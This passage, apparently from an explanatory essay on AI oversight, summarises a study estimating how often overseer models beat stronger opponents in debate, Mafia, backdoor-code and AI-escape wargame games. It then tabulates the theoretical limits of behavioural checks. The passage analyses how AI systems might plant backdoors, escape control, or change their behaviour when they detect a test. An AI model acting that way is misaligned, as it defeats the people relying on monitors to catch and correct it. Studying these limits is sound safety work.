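Experiments can estimate how quickly oversight weakens as the gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings gives their chances of winning. A player rated D points below an opponent wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

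which is 50% for equal ratings, 24% for a difference of 200 points and 9% for 400. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. Language models played a game both as the overseer and as the opponent trying to defeat oversight.
2. The results gave each model a separate rating in each role.
3. The researchers compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and fitted lines to the relationship.
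4. They used the lines to calculate an overseer's chance against an opponent with a higher general rating.

They also calculated whether intermediate models could help. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step.

Suppose a model's rating in each role rises by one point for each point of general rating, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage against an equally capable opponent. Against an opponent 400 general points stronger, the overseer wins 50% of the time. With one intermediate model, the overseer has a 200-point advantage at each step and wins 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. Without the 400-point advantage, oversight would succeed 9% of the time in one step and 6% in two. Intermediate models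 therefore help only if the game favors the overseer strongly enough.

Engels and colleagues estimated the following success rates for a gap of 400 general points, using the best number of steps for each game:

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As a group of five, identify one hidden opponent | 13.5% |
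| Backdoor code | Detect a hidden flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate did best, but its 51.7% is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The trends are more encouraging. More capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the backdoor game, opponents gained more from general capability than overseers did, but only by producing more backdoors that worked. Overseers detected these about as often as the ones from weaker opponents.

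These percentages are a poor guide to systems in 2026. Nobody played the multi-step games, so the success rates come entirely from the fitted lines. The 14 models in the study, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to the ChatGPT-4o of early 2025, spanned only 274 rating points, so even a 400-point gap lies beyond the data. Models such as GPT-5.6 Sol are much more capable, and the trends may stop being linear before that level.

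The models also played their roles by following a prompt, whereas a policy trained against an overseer might learn better strategies. The calculation assumes the steps are independent, but overseers with similar blind spots could fail together. The method would still work for current models, and repeating it would show whether overseers or their opponents have improved more since 2025.

### Which limits apply to which checks

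Any check bases its verdict on evidence, so two policies that produce the same evidence have the same chance of passing. This is a problem when one policy is reliable and the other isn't. Such a pair exists for a test that always shows guardrails, but not for Freivalds' test, because every wrong matrix product has at least an even chance of failing each trial.

The other proved limits apply only to certain kinds of checks:

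| Limit | Checks it applies to | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| No rulebook accepts every safe program and no unsafe one | Complete checks, which must accept everything safe | Reject some safe programs |
| Verification can be infeasibly hard | Checks that must give the right answer for any network | Restrict the design, or require a proof |
| Passing tests does not identify a policy | Behavioral checks that use a finite set of situations | Make tests resemble real use, or examine more than behavior |
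| Policies neglect unmeasured qualities | Fixed checks with blind spots that influence training | Choose at random what to measure |

Most of these limits depend little on the policy's capability. Even a short program that searches for a counterexample to the Goldbach conjecture is a problem for a complete rulebook, and a 3-billion-parameter model can switch its behavior in response to a cue. A checker far more capable than the policy would face the same obstacles. The capability gap matters directly only for the memory that an always-correct checker needs, for Wang and Huang's unproven conjectures, and for the estimates from the oversight games. None of the theorems proves that a stronger policy must defeat a check that may reject good work, can examine more than behavior, and varies what it measures.
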